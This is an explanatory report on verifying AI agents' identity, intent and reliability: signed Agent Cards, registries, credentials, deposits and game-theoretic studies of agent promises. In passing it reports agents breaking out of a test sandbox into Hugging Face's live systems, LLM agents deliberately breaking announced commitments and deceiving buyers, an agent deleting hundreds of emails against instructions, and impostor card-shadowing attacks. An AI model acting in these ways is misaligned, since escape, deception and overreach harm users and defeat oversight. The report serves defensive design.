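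Passing the test doesn't show who the agent is or whether it has a particular skill. An agent that follows a story about enzymes may still translate German contracts poorly. The test would suit a service that wants to admit only working AI agents, but an orchestrator choosing a specialist would need a challenge from the specialist's field. Passing also doesn't guarantee that the same model will do the actual work, since the agent's operator could hand it to a cheaper one.

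Once a challenge's story and answers become public, a simple program could look them up, so the operator also has to retire the story and write new ones. Xu and colleagues' trial set allowed 540 combinations of stories and questions, but they all came from 20 sets of stories.

### What past performance proves

A marketplace that runs the tools it lists can record what they return. Tang and colleagues suggest showing each tool's record beside its description, so that a buyer could see that a tool had never returned a sales rank, even if its seller claimed it could. Unlike a trial, such a record draws on many real jobs and costs the buyer nothing.

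A tool's track record in a marketplace shows how it performed on earlier customers' jobs. A buyer with a different kind of job learns less from it, and a new tool has no record. The marketplace may also record only that a tool returned something, not whether the customer could use it.

Long records are slow to reveal a change. Suppose an agent has completed 950 of 1,000 jobs when its provider switches to a cheaper model, and the next 50 jobs all fail. Its lifetime success rate is still:

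950 ÷ 1,050 = 90 percent

The rate over the last 50 jobs is zero. Showing recent results separately would expose the problem sooner, although a short window is noisier and easier for a few fake customers to distort. Starting a new record whenever the agent's version changes would work better, but nobody checks the version on an Agent Card, so a provider can replace the model and keep the old version number and the good record.

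## Declarations of intent and allegiance

Ships' crews can type anything in the destination field of their AIS broadcasts. In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, some ships near the Strait of Hormuz replaced their destination with messages such as "CHINA OWNER". China is Iran's most important economic partner, and Iran had said that it was attacking only ships linked to the United States or Israel. The crews were declaring their allegiance to anyone who might be choosing targets. Nobody can test an allegiance or a plan with a trial run, as a buyer can test a tool.

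### Ships that declared a link to China

News organisations reported different numbers of these ships. Ma (2026), in *Forget the U.S. Navy*, cited a Financial Times count of at least 10 in the first week of the war. AFP's *Ships brandish China-links to weave through Strait of Hormuz* counted around 30 on 10 March, and the Associated Press (2026) found at least eight on 12 March. All three counts used MarineTraffic data, so the totals probably differ because of which messages and waters each count included.

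Declaring a link to China took almost no effort. Some ships showed the message for only a few minutes while stationary, according to AFP, and the *Iron Maiden* and the *Sino Ocean* removed it once they were through the strait. Another ship, the tanker *Bogazici*, declared a different link, crossing with the message "Muslim Vsl Turkish".

The table shows what reporters found out about nine ships that declared a Chinese link.

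| Ship | Known link to China | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Iron Maiden* | Operator in Shanghai, but the owner's address leads to a Japanese company | Left the Gulf in early March |
| *KSL Hengyang*, *Sino Ocean* | Chinese owners or managers | Left the Gulf on 7–8 March |
| *Guan Yuan Fu Xing* | Not reported | Passed through the strait on 9 March |
| *Skywave* | None in ship databases | Reached the Gulf of Oman on 11 March |
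| *Bailian Star* | Ultimate owner unknown | Left the Gulf on 12 March |
| *Source Blessing* | Chinese owner | Falling debris started a fire on board on 12 March |
| *CSCL Indian Ocean*, *CSCL Arctic Ocean* | Cosco, a Chinese state-owned company, operates both | Iran turned them back on 27 March, and they crossed by 30 March |

Most of the eight ships in the Associated Press count did not fly China's flag, but a ship's flag is often a poor guide to who owns it. Ownership can also be ambiguous. Gemmell and Soon (2026), in *Bulk Carrier Claiming to Be Chinese Passes Through Hormuz Strait*, traced the *Iron Maiden* to both Shanghai and Japan, so the claim "CHINA OWNER" may have been wrong even though the ship had a link to China.

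In early March, the Lloyd's List article *More Chinese-linked vessels broadcast identity to transit Hormuz, but tankers stay away* reported finding no ship that claimed a link to China without a verifiable one. About a week later, the publication's *China-linked Hormuz transits retreat to shipping’s opaque fringes* named the *Bailian Star* and the *Skywave*, whose records do not show a Chinese owner. Missing records do not prove that either ship lied, and none of these reports established that any ship had.

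There is also no good evidence that the message protected anyone. Several ships declared a link to China and crossed safely, but others crossed with AIS switched off. Nobody has compared similar ships that did and did not declare a link. Ana Subasic, an analyst at Kpler, told the Associated Press that Iran and its allies had generally avoided ships linked to China, so a genuinely Chinese ship might have been safe without the message. China's big state-owned tanker fleets, which had the strongest claim to the label, stayed out of the strait.

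The harm to ships that declared a link is also hard to interpret. The *Source Blessing* was inside the Gulf, not crossing the strait, and its operator said nobody had attacked it directly. On 4 May an attack hit a Chinese-owned tanker marked "CHINA OWNER & CREW", according to Chinese media reports cited in *China confirms attack on oil tanker in Strait of Hormuz* (Jackson and Li, 2026). Security sources believed the tanker was the *JV Innovation*. The article does not make clear whether the words were on the ship itself or in its AIS broadcast, or whether the attacker had seen them.

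By late March, Iran was vetting ships instead of relying on what they declared about themselves. The Lloyd's List article *Tehran’s ‘toll booth’ system is now controlling Hormuz traffic* reports that operators had to send intermediaries the ship's IMO number, its chain of owners, its cargo documents and a full crew list. If Iran's Revolutionary Guard approved, it issued a clearance code, checked the code by radio as the ship approached, and sent a boat to escort the ship through a single corridor.

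Even a true declaration did not guarantee passage. The Guard turned back the two Cosco ships, which were undoubtedly Chinese and had been declared as such, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Turns Back Chinese Ships from Hormuz as IGRC Blames Trump* (2026). The Guard said it was responding to President Trump's statement that the strait was open. Three days later, Argus Media's *Hormuz traffic picks up as ULCCs cross strait* (2026) reported that both ships had crossed.

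### When a free statement carries information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. According to the summary of the theory in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), cheap talk can carry information if the speaker's and listener's interests are similar enough. A "babbling" outcome is also possible, in which the words carry no information and listeners ignore them.

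When two ships are approaching head-on and one announces a turn to starboard, the other can reasonably believe it, because a false announcement could sink them both. But a ship that claims to be Chinese to avoid an attack benefits from being believed whether or not the claim is true, so a ship with no Chinese link has the same reason to make the claim as a ship with one.

How much a declaration is worth then depends on how many others copy it. Let *p* be the share of ships that have the link, and suppose they all declare it. Let *c* be the share of the remaining ships that copy them. The chance that a declaration is true is:

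*p* ÷ (*p* + *c* × (1 − *p*))

As an illustration, with invented figures, take 1,000 ships of which 100 have the link.

| Share of other ships that copy | True declarations | False declarations | Chance that a declaration is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| One fifth | 100 | 180 | 100 ÷ 280 = about 36% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

When every ship declares the link, the chance that a declaring ship has it is just the original 10 percent. Even uncommon copying can make declarations less reliable, because ships without the link outnumber those with it by nine to one. Copying can also lead to more copying. In the middle row, the listener can be certain that the 720 silent ships lack the link. If the listener is looking for targets, silence is dangerous, so more of those ships have a reason to start declaring.

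A false claimant will copy a statement if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. Typing "CHINA OWNER" takes almost no effort, so any deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as a listener who checks ownership records and punishes liars. Iran's demand for documents made lying harder in this way, although such records can be incomplete, as with one ship whose ultimate owner is unknown.

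Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job markets explains how a signal can stay believable without any check. Suppose able students find a degree easier to earn than less able ones do. A degree can then show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful. An expensive signal is not enough, because if everyone pays the same price, anyone who wants the reward badly enough will pay it. The signal separates true claimants from false ones only if:

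cost to a true claimant < benefit of being believed < cost to a false claimant

### What an AI agent can declare about its purpose

An AI agent that asks another for help also has to describe its purpose in free text, and the receiving agent has to infer from that text what the sender wants. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity software for agents, points out that an A2A task carries no declared intent. The task has an ID, a status, a history and space for extra data, but no field that names the work. The message that opens a task does not name a skill from the Agent Card either.

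In MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, each request names the tool, so a server can refuse any tool that isn't on its permitted list. But the name doesn't show why the agent wants to use the tool. A request to restart a company's payment service looks the same whether the agent is trying to fix a fault or cause one.

A stated purpose can also be true and still omit how an agent is pursuing it. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI evaluation in which agents had the legitimate goal of solving a set of security problems. They broke out of their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of anything that would help. If another system had asked these agents what they were doing, they could have honestly answered "solving a security benchmark" without mentioning the break-in.

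### Agents that announce one action and take another

Researchers have used simple games to measure how often language models do what they said they would. In one, five diners agree to split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If everyone orders cheaply, each diner comes out ahead by:

5 − (10 ÷ 5) = $3

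If one diner promises to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, the bill rises to $16. That diner gets 10 − 3.20 = $6.80, and the others get 5 − 3.20 = $1.80 each. If all five do this, each gets $2.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games. The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average, and rates ranged from 29.4 percent for the small model Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke promises 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, compared with 38.4 percent when their gain came at the group's expense.

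The researchers assigned each announcement, told the model it had made that announcement, and instructed it to maximise its own payout. The figure is therefore better evidence of how models treat a commitment that conflicts with their instructions than of how often they make promises they don't intend to keep. The models often didn't mention in their explanations that they were breaking a promise, but the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning.

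In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose an action. The table shows how much the results varied between games when all five agents ran on the same model.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
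|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (shared project) | 96.7% (splitting the bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (shared project) | 61.9% (finding a volunteer) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (sharing a lake's fish) | 98.6% (avoiding a crowded bar) |

The shared project resembles the case of the two approaching ships. Everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so an agent that promises full effort and then holds back lowers its own reward too. Cheap talk should work well there, and for two of the models it mostly did. An agent's record of keeping its word in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that it will do so in a task with different incentives.

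In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan, so the agent had usually planned the mismatch. The prompt makes this weaker evidence of deceit, because it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The software also showed the agent its plan again before each later step. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

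Breaking an announcement was not always selfish. When five Llama agents split the bill, they nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning close to the full $3 each. A listener who knew this habit could have predicted their orders very well, because even a false announcement is informative when it is reliably connected to what the agent does.

Mixed groups did worse because Llama tended to treat others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude did not. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of $0.82 a round, compared with $2.37 for each of the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02, compared with $2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though every agent could see after each round which agents had done what they announced.

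Groups of GPT and Claude agents became honest without becoming more cooperative. In the first round, about 90 percent of their announcements were false, because they promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but each still earned only $2. An orchestrator that chose partners by how often they kept their word would rate these agents highly, although they never helped the group.

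Some promises are false from the start because the agent has no means of keeping them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies these promises and distinguishes them from ones the agent could have kept but broke. For example, an agent might promise to check on a delivery tomorrow when its software gives it no way to act after the conversation ends. It may not be planning to deceive anyone. An agent relying on the promise could catch the problem by checking whether the other agent has a scheduler and lasting memory, which is easier than finding out what it intends.

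### Promises of quality with money behind them

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether a deposit makes sellers' promises more reliable. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose to make good or poor products and could advertise either as good. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

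| Quality | Cost to make | Price if advertised honestly | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Poor | $2 | $3 | $4 |

An honest seller makes $4 on a good product. A seller who passes off a poor product as good makes $8 − $2 = $6, and the buyer loses $4.

In one version of the market, buyers could judge sellers only by their ratings. In the other, sellers could also guarantee a product they advertised as good by putting down an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If the claim was false, the buyer received the deposit and the seller lost $2 overall (8 − 2 − 8 = −2). An honest seller got the deposit back. The guarantee is therefore a costly signal of the kind Spence described, because it costs the seller $8 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true.

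If buyers challenge a false guarantee with probability *q*, a dishonest seller's average profit is 6 − 8*q* dollars. This is less than the honest profit of $4 when *q* is above one quarter, so honesty can be more profitable even if not every buyer is vigilant.

The table gives averages over five runs, except for the deceptive share, which is calculated from the first two rows.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
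|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Deceptive share | 13% | 3% |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell by about two-thirds, and buyers and sellers both did better. The result probably understates how well ratings work in a real market, because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, and a bad rating never lost a seller a customer. In the ratings-only market, a seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every sale, but the GPT-4o sellers cheated on about one in eight.

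When asked, all sellers in the ratings-only market said they planned to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. A deposit still works in the last round because a seller who cheats loses it immediately. It made cheating less profitable without requiring buyers to know sellers' plans.

Guarantees were less reliable when sellers were under pressure. Lei and colleagues let the sellers exchange messages and introduced news of higher fees, heavy debts or a price war. With guarantees, there were no deceptive sales under higher fees and an average of 1.0 under heavy debts. In the price war there were 8.0, only slightly fewer than the 9.8 with ratings alone, and the results varied widely between runs. The ratings-only markets had far fewer deceptive sales under pressure than the 45.8 in the original test, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable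 because sellers in the original test could not exchange messages.

### What can replace a statement of intent

A relying agent can ask for an instruction signed by the user instead of accepting the other agent's account of what the user wants, as agent payment protocols do. If a user signs an instruction that allows an agent to buy one pair of running shoes for up to $120, a shop can check the signature with the user's public key and refuse a $300 order. The signature shows what the user authorised, but the agent could still be planning to buy the worst pair under $120 from a seller that pays it a commission.

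AGNTCY sketches a similar approval for other kinds of work. In its example, an engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout is slow and fix it if that is safe. A specialist agent finds that it needs to restart the payment service, and a request for approval goes to the engineer. If the engineer agrees, an issuer creates a short-lived permission that names the engineer, the agents, the task, the action and the one service it covers. AGNTCY does not issue such permissions yet.

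The permission would cover the restart but not the engineer's original goal. A server can check whether a request is for a restart of the payment service, but it cannot check free text such as "fix it if that is safe". It would therefore accept an unsafe restart if the permission was still valid.

An agent's own declarations can also be useful if they only narrow its permissions. AGNTCY proposes an addition to A2A, not yet registered, in which an agent states in a fixed format which skill, actions and resources its request involves. The declaration could only reduce what the agent was already allowed to do. For example, if an agent with permission to read logs and restart services declared that it would only read logs, the receiver would refuse a restart. An agent would gain nothing by declaring a power it did not have.

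The receiver still has to compare the declared job with the actual work, because an agent might declare one job and describe another in its message. An agent that only reads logs could also pass on what it finds. The limit applies whatever the agent is planning.

Deposits and penalties suit promises that someone can check later, such as a delivery date or a minimum quality. The parties need to agree on what counts as a breach and who decides. This was easy in the simulated market because buyers always learned a product's true quality, but a secret misuse of data might never lead to a claim.

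The deposit also has to be large enough. A penalty deters cheating only if:

chance of being caught × deposit > extra profit from cheating

Suppose an agent puts down a $500 deposit, which it forfeits if caught cheating, and has an 80 percent chance of being caught if it cheats. Its expected loss from cheating is $400, enough to deter it when cheating would bring in an extra $100. If cheating on the next job would bring in an extra $5,000, the same deposit will not deter it, and other agents cannot tell from the deposit in advance that it plans to cheat.

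## How credentials and registries would identify AI agents

Deposits and reputations deter cheating only if an agent can't switch to a new identity. The used-car seller switched identities by closing accounts with bad ratings and opening new ones. An AI agent is a program that its operator can copy, move to another computer or connect to a different model, so it isn't obvious what should count as the same agent.

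### What an agent's identity can rest on

The table shows five possible bases for the identity of the agent that translates German contracts. It also shows what happens if somebody copies the program without its secret key, or if the company changes the model behind it.

| Identity rests on | Question it answers | If somebody copies the program | If the company replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
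| A web domain | Does the owner of this domain vouch for the agent? | A copy on another domain has a different identity | No change |
| A company | Which business is responsible for the agent? | The company's own copies share its identity, and an outsider's copy has none | No change |
| A user | On whose behalf is the agent acting? | The copy cannot show that it acts for the user | No change |
| A running program | Did the company start this program on its own computers? | Copies that the company starts in the same way share an identity, and copies elsewhere have none | No change, unless the identity includes a check of the software |
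| A model | Which model writes the translations? | Every copy has the same identity, even at a rival company | New identity |

A customer who wants compensation for a bad translation needs to know which company is behind the agent, while one who chose the agent for its test scores needs to know which model it uses, because the other four kinds of identity stay the same when the company switches to a cheaper model. Most agents that rely on another agent will therefore need more than one kind of identity for it.

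A copy of an agent that includes its secret key can pass as the original wherever a signature is the only proof of identity. One protection is to keep the key in a keystore, a separate device or program that signs on request and never releases the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design in which the agent and the keystore both register before any session begins, so an unknown program cannot request a signature. An intruder who takes over the registered agent could still request one.

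### Checking a signed Agent Card

Suppose an orchestrator is about to use the route planner from Example Geo Services, a fictional company in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. It must take six steps to verify with reasonable confidence that it has reached the company's own agent.

1. *Obtain the card.* The orchestrator downloads the card over an encrypted connection. It now knows that a server at that domain sent the text, but not who wrote it. If the card has no signature, the check ends here, because A2A makes signing optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that the protocol offers this assurance only where agents choose to sign.

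2. *Find the public key.* The signature comes with the key's ID and often the address of a file of public keys. The orchestrator can fetch the key from there or use one that its owner stored earlier. It now has a key to test, but does not know whose it is. An impostor can put the address of its own key file on a forged card.

3. *Verify the signature.* The orchestrator's software checks the signature against the card's text and the key. If the check passes, somebody with the matching secret key signed exactly this text, but the orchestrator still doesn't know who.

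4. *Confirm who owns the key.* In the specification's sample card, the key file and the agent share a parent domain, but the company's website is on a different one. The card alone therefore does not connect the key to the company. The orchestrator's owner needs other evidence, such as a certificate, a registry entry or a key that the company supplied with a contract. With that evidence, the orchestrator knows that the company's key signed the card, but not whether the key is still good.

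5. *Check for expiry and revocation.* The specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but its rules for verification do not explain how a client learns that a company has revoked one. The company can delete the key from its key file, but an orchestrator that saved the key earlier may not notice. The card has no expiry field and the signature needs no date, so an old card still passes if the company has kept the same key. At best, the orchestrator knows that the key was good when it last looked.

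6. *Confirm that the agent holds the key.* Anyone can copy a public card, signature included. A copier cannot change the address on it without breaking the signature, so requests still go to the address that the company signed, and the server's web certificate shows that it controls that domain. For direct proof, the orchestrator could send a random number for the agent to sign with the card's key, but the specification's verification steps do not include this. A correct answer would show that the agent can use the company's key, but not which model it runs or how well it plans routes.

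An orchestrator that skipped the fourth step would be open to what Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an impostor copies a trusted card and changes only the address for requests. The impostor can sign the altered card with its own key, and the signature will be valid. If the company keeps the card and the key file on the same server, an intruder who breaks into its website could similarly replace both. An orchestrator that stored the genuine key beforehand would catch this.

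Signing and verification take little time. *Cartograph* (2026), a design for a registry of tools, reports signing 22 descriptions in under 50 milliseconds and verifying each in under one millisecond. Managing the keys is harder. A company changing keys can sign its card with both the old and new keys, so that clients with either key can verify it. But the specification recommends only that clients verify at least one signature, so a thief with the old key can forge cards until clients stop accepting that key.

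A2A's Python and JavaScript software kits can already sign and verify cards, but developers have to set this up. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verifying are separate options, according to its *Card Signing*. So a company can sign its card correctly and still have clients that never check the signature.

### Registries based on web domains

A registry can make several of these steps easier. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, from September 2026, proposes a system modelled on the internet's directory of names, the domain name system (DNS). A central body called the root keeps a list of approved registries. The registries register agents, and search services called resolvers copy the registries' records and answer queries.

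To register its agent, the translation company generates a pair of keys and sends the registry its domain name, the public key and a description of the agent. The registry has the company publish a code in the domain's DNS records to prove that it controls the domain. The registry then names the agent by adding its own ending to the company's domain, issues certificates, and records the registration in a log that makes later changes visible.

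A customer's agent that searches for a contract translator gets these details from a resolver and can choose how much to check.

| Level | What the customer's agent checks | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The translator's certificates, over a connection on which both agents prove that they hold their keys | It has reached the agent that the registry registered |
| Enhanced | The log as well | The certificate matches the logged registration |
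| Advanced | Signed DNS records as well | The DNS records for the agent's name contain the same key |

The system handles key ownership, expiry and proof of possession, which A2A largely leaves to the orchestrator's owner. But the customer has to trust the registry, because a dishonest one could certify an impostor. The root can revoke a whole registry and broadcast the revocation to resolvers.

The researchers' prototype took an average of 58 milliseconds to register an agent and 25 milliseconds to answer a query, although about 1% of queries took 165 milliseconds or longer. It handled more than 19,000 registrations or 29,000 queries a second. The registration time probably excludes the wait for a company to publish its DNS code, which can take minutes. The tests did not measure how quickly a revocation reached customers, which matters more after a theft than query speed.

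A valid registration does not show that the translations are good. The company supplied the description, and the "agent review" in the timing tests covered only the agent's name.

*Cartograph* has the registry's operator generate and sign a description of each tool, so the publisher's own text never reaches the software that ranks the tools. That would have stopped the sellers in the *Toolflation* experiment from winning business by rewriting their descriptions. If an intruder alters the search index, the operator can rebuild it from the signed descriptions. The operator's description of a tool could still be wrong.

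### Decentralised identifiers and badges

An agent's owner can create a decentralised identifier (DID) for it without a registry assigning one. The owner generates a pair of keys and creates the identifier from the public one. Anyone can use the identifier to look up a short document, often on a blockchain, that contains the public key and the agent's addresses. The agent proves the identifier is its own by signing with the secret key.

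This covers finding the key and proving possession, but it doesn't show who the owner is. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026), a proposal for holding agents accountable, assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. A relying agent therefore also needs a credential from an issuer it trusts.

AGNTCY's agent badge is a credential of this kind. A company can register its agent with the service that manages its logins, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, and AGNTCY derives the agent's identifier from that registration. An issuer then signs the badge and publishes it on a server where outsiders can verify it, even if they have never dealt with the company.

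For an A2A agent, the badge contains the Agent Card word for word. Another agent that verifies the badge learns who issued it, but the issuer has signed the first agent's description of itself, including any exaggeration. AGNTCY notes that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. A company can also register a self-issued identity, and the badge may then prove little more than the company's own signature on the card would.

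Some cards contain details that a company would rather not show everyone. *Agent-SD-JWT*, a draft from February 2026, would let an agent reveal only selected fields of a signed card. The issuer signs a hash of each field, which is a short code calculated from the field's contents. The receiver recalculates the hashes of the revealed fields and checks that they match the signed ones. The translation company could, for example, show everyone its languages but show its list of internal services only to customers.

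An issuer can publish revocations on a blockchain, where everyone can check the same list. But someone still has to notice and report the problem with a credential, and agents relying on the credential have to check the list.

AGNTCY has released its identifiers and badges, while the scheme from Ramil and colleagues is a research proposal.

### Identifying programs inside a company

A company can identify its own agents more directly because it controls the computers they run on. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs, and SPIRE is software that checks where each program is running and then gives it a certificate. Red Hat uses both in Kagenti, its system for managing AI agents.

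Kagenti ties each Agent Card to a name with three parts: the organisation's trust domain, the section of the platform where the program runs, and the account it runs under. Only a program with the right name may serve the card. If another program publishes a copy of the organisation's "Payment Processor" card from a different account, the check fails. In audit mode, Kagenti logs the failure but still trusts the card, so the organisation can find mistakes before enforcing the rule. In strict mode, Kagenti marks the card as untrusted and can cut off most of the program's network traffic.

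The certificate establishes which program owns the key, because SPIRE identified the program before issuing the certificate to it. But ten copies of that program running under the same account share a name, and the name stays the same if the company changes the model. Ramil and colleagues also point out that SPIFFE identifies the infrastructure on which an agent runs, not the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

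Red Hat's OpenShift platform includes SPIRE-based identity. Kagenti's checks work today but are still in open development and not part of a supported product.

A company's internal names mean little to its partners. According to AGNTCY, a company whose agents call a partner's agents usually has to register each agent with that partner's login system. A company with 20 agents and 15 partners would need:

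20 × 15 = 300 registrations

A draft internet standard would let an agent use a web address as its login name. The partner fetches the agent's details and public key from that address, so nobody has to register the agent beforehand. The July 2026 version of MCP's authorisation rules already recommends this method when the two sides have no existing registration.

### Signed requests from browsing agents

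Agents that browse the web can sign their requests, which gives websites better evidence of their identity than a software name that anyone can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, describes how to do this. Each request names a website that publishes the operator's public keys at a fixed path. The receiving site fetches the right key and checks the signature.

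*How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a guide from the security company Castle, includes an example of a signed request from an OpenAI agent. The signature expires one hour after it is created, so a thief could not use a recorded request for long. The request also includes a value that a site can use to reject a second copy within that hour.

The signature identifies an agent's operator, not its user. *The age of agents*, by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, defines a "signed agent" as one that a user generally directs but whose requests the browsing platform signs. A person shopping for shoes and a person looking for weaknesses in the shop's website could therefore send requests with the same identity. This fits the standard's purpose, since the IETF working group set out to authenticate automated software as belonging to a particular company,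 developer or product.

The method is in use, although its standard is still a draft. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI's agent as verified and gives the location of its public keys. Search Engine Journal's *All you need to know about Cloudflare's agent readiness score* describes adoption as almost zero outside Cloudflare's own properties. The IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

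### Proving that an agent acts for a user

After a server authenticates the agent behind a request, it still has to decide whether that agent may do what it asks. In A2A, each server sets its own rules for this, which can depend on the skill, action or data involved.

When an agent acts for a user, the server also needs evidence of what the user allowed. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, a session token contains the agent's identity, the widest range of actions it may take, a quota, an expiry time and the user's exact request. The system records the request before the agent reads any outside content, and the agent cannot change it afterwards. If the agent later reads hidden instructions on a web page, another program can still compare the agent's actions with the user's request. However, if the request is vague, the program has little to compare them with.

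Proof is more complicated when one agent passes work to another. AGNTCY's sample approval for the engineer with the slow checkout shows one way to record the chain. It names the engineer as the source of the authority, the specialist agent as the one now using it, and the orchestrator as the agent that passed on the job. It also identifies a key that the specialist must prove it holds. A server could then respond to requests as follows:

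| Request | Is this the right agent? | Is the action allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist asks to restart the payment service | Yes | Yes |
| The specialist asks to delete payment records | Yes | No, because the approval covers only a restart |
| The specialist asks for a restart after the approval has expired | Yes | No |
| Another agent sends a stolen copy of the approval | No, because it lacks the specialist's key | The server stops before checking |

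In the second and third rows, the agent is who it claims to be, but the server still refuses to delete the records. A server that checked only identity would have deleted them.

In AGNTCY's plan, permissions get narrower each time one agent delegates to another, so an agent can never have more power than the one that delegated to it. The A2A specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because otherwise every agent along a chain might be able to read them. According to AGNTCY, the protocol's working draft adds that an approval for one step does not automatically cover later messages in the same task.

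Approvals tied to a single task are still only planned, but AGNTCY's software can already enforce standing rules. An administrator can let an agent use a particular tool, block that use, or require a person to approve it. The software checks the rule each time the agent calls the tool, so a change can take effect on the next call. The administrator can therefore withdraw a permission without revoking the agent's identity.

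Some agents create new agents to handle parts of a job. *A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026), an August draft by an individual author, proposes that an issuer sign a template for each type of agent. Each new agent would have a chain of signatures leading back to its template, and a receiver would reject the agent if any link failed. This would distinguish an authorised copy from an unauthorised one. But the template shows only how an agent started, and a web page or another agent's message may have changed its behaviour since.

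### Proving which model is running

Attestation is evidence from a computer about the software it is running. SPIRE's check of where a program runs is a basic form. In a stronger form, a chip with a protected area computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the expected software started on a genuine chip.

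If the hash also covers the model's weights, even a tiny change to them produces a different hash. The verifier can then confirm that the translation agent still runs the model that earned its test scores, but only if it has the correct hash and someone has tested the model with that hash. The hash may also not cover the agent's private instructions, and in the TrustFork experiment such instructions made a subagent dangerous even when its model was genuine.

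Many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers. Attesting the agent's own computer then provides no evidence about the model unless the provider attests its servers too.

A hash written into a credential is much weaker evidence of which model an agent is running than a hash that a chip has just measured. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. The credential's signature remains valid, but the hash in it is the old model's.

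One proposal compares an agent's behaviour over time with its registered model. It avoids protected chips so that it can work on a wider range of computers. The proposal includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, this check can detect a swapped model without relying on an issuer. In practice, it should be better at detecting a much worse model than one that performs about as well as the original. A legitimate upgrade could also trigger an alarm if the company forgot to update the agent's record.

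## Who would issue agent credentials and what they could vouch for

An agent that accepts a credential trusts its issuer. If an issuer signs a statement that the translation company's agent makes errors in fewer than one percent of German contracts, a customer's agent no longer has to take the company's word for it, but it must trust that the issuer tested the translation agent properly. Agents that use a shared directory instead of an institution to look up one another's keys still place some trust in the directory, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out.

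On the web, browser makers decide which certificate issuers to accept. AI agents have no widely trusted issuer yet, according to Reid and colleagues. The table compares the candidate issuers.

| Possible issuer | What it can know about an agent | What it gains by issuing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain authority, such as a web certificate company | Whether the applicant controls a web domain | Fees, or more use of its directory |
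| AI company | Which of its models answers the agent's requests, and which customer pays | Customers who need verified agents |
| Platform that hosts agents | Which account registered the agent, what it may access and what it has done on the platform | Influence over which agents reach its users |
| Government | Which person or company is legally responsible | The ability to trace agents and enforce the law |
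| Professional or certification body | How the agent did in the body's own tests | Fees, and influence over standards |
| Open network | What the agent has done in public, and which account says it runs the agent | More participants |

The issuers that know the most about an agent often have an interest in approving it. An AI company can see which model is running, but if it certifies that its own model translates well, the credential is another self-declaration. A certification body is more independent, though the applicant usually pays its fees.

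An issuer can also let others examine its evidence. The sample credential in *AgentDID* includes a link to the full test report and a hash of the test data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps identity and reliability in separate documents. An identity credential states who is acting and with what authority, and a profile makes a limited claim about reliability.

An issuer can also vouch more safely for a limit that software enforces than for an instruction the agent is supposed to follow. In a public comment to the US government, astral100 (2026) describes an incident in which Meta's director of AI alignment told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent, which had full access to the director's email, lost the instruction when it condensed its memory and deleted hundreds of messages. An issuer that had read the agent's instructions beforehand could have honestly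 certified that the agent asked before acting, and the certification would have become false once the agent lost the instruction. A credential stating that the agent's account had no permission to delete email would have stayed true as long as the email service enforced the limit.

### From IDs for AI systems to company credentials

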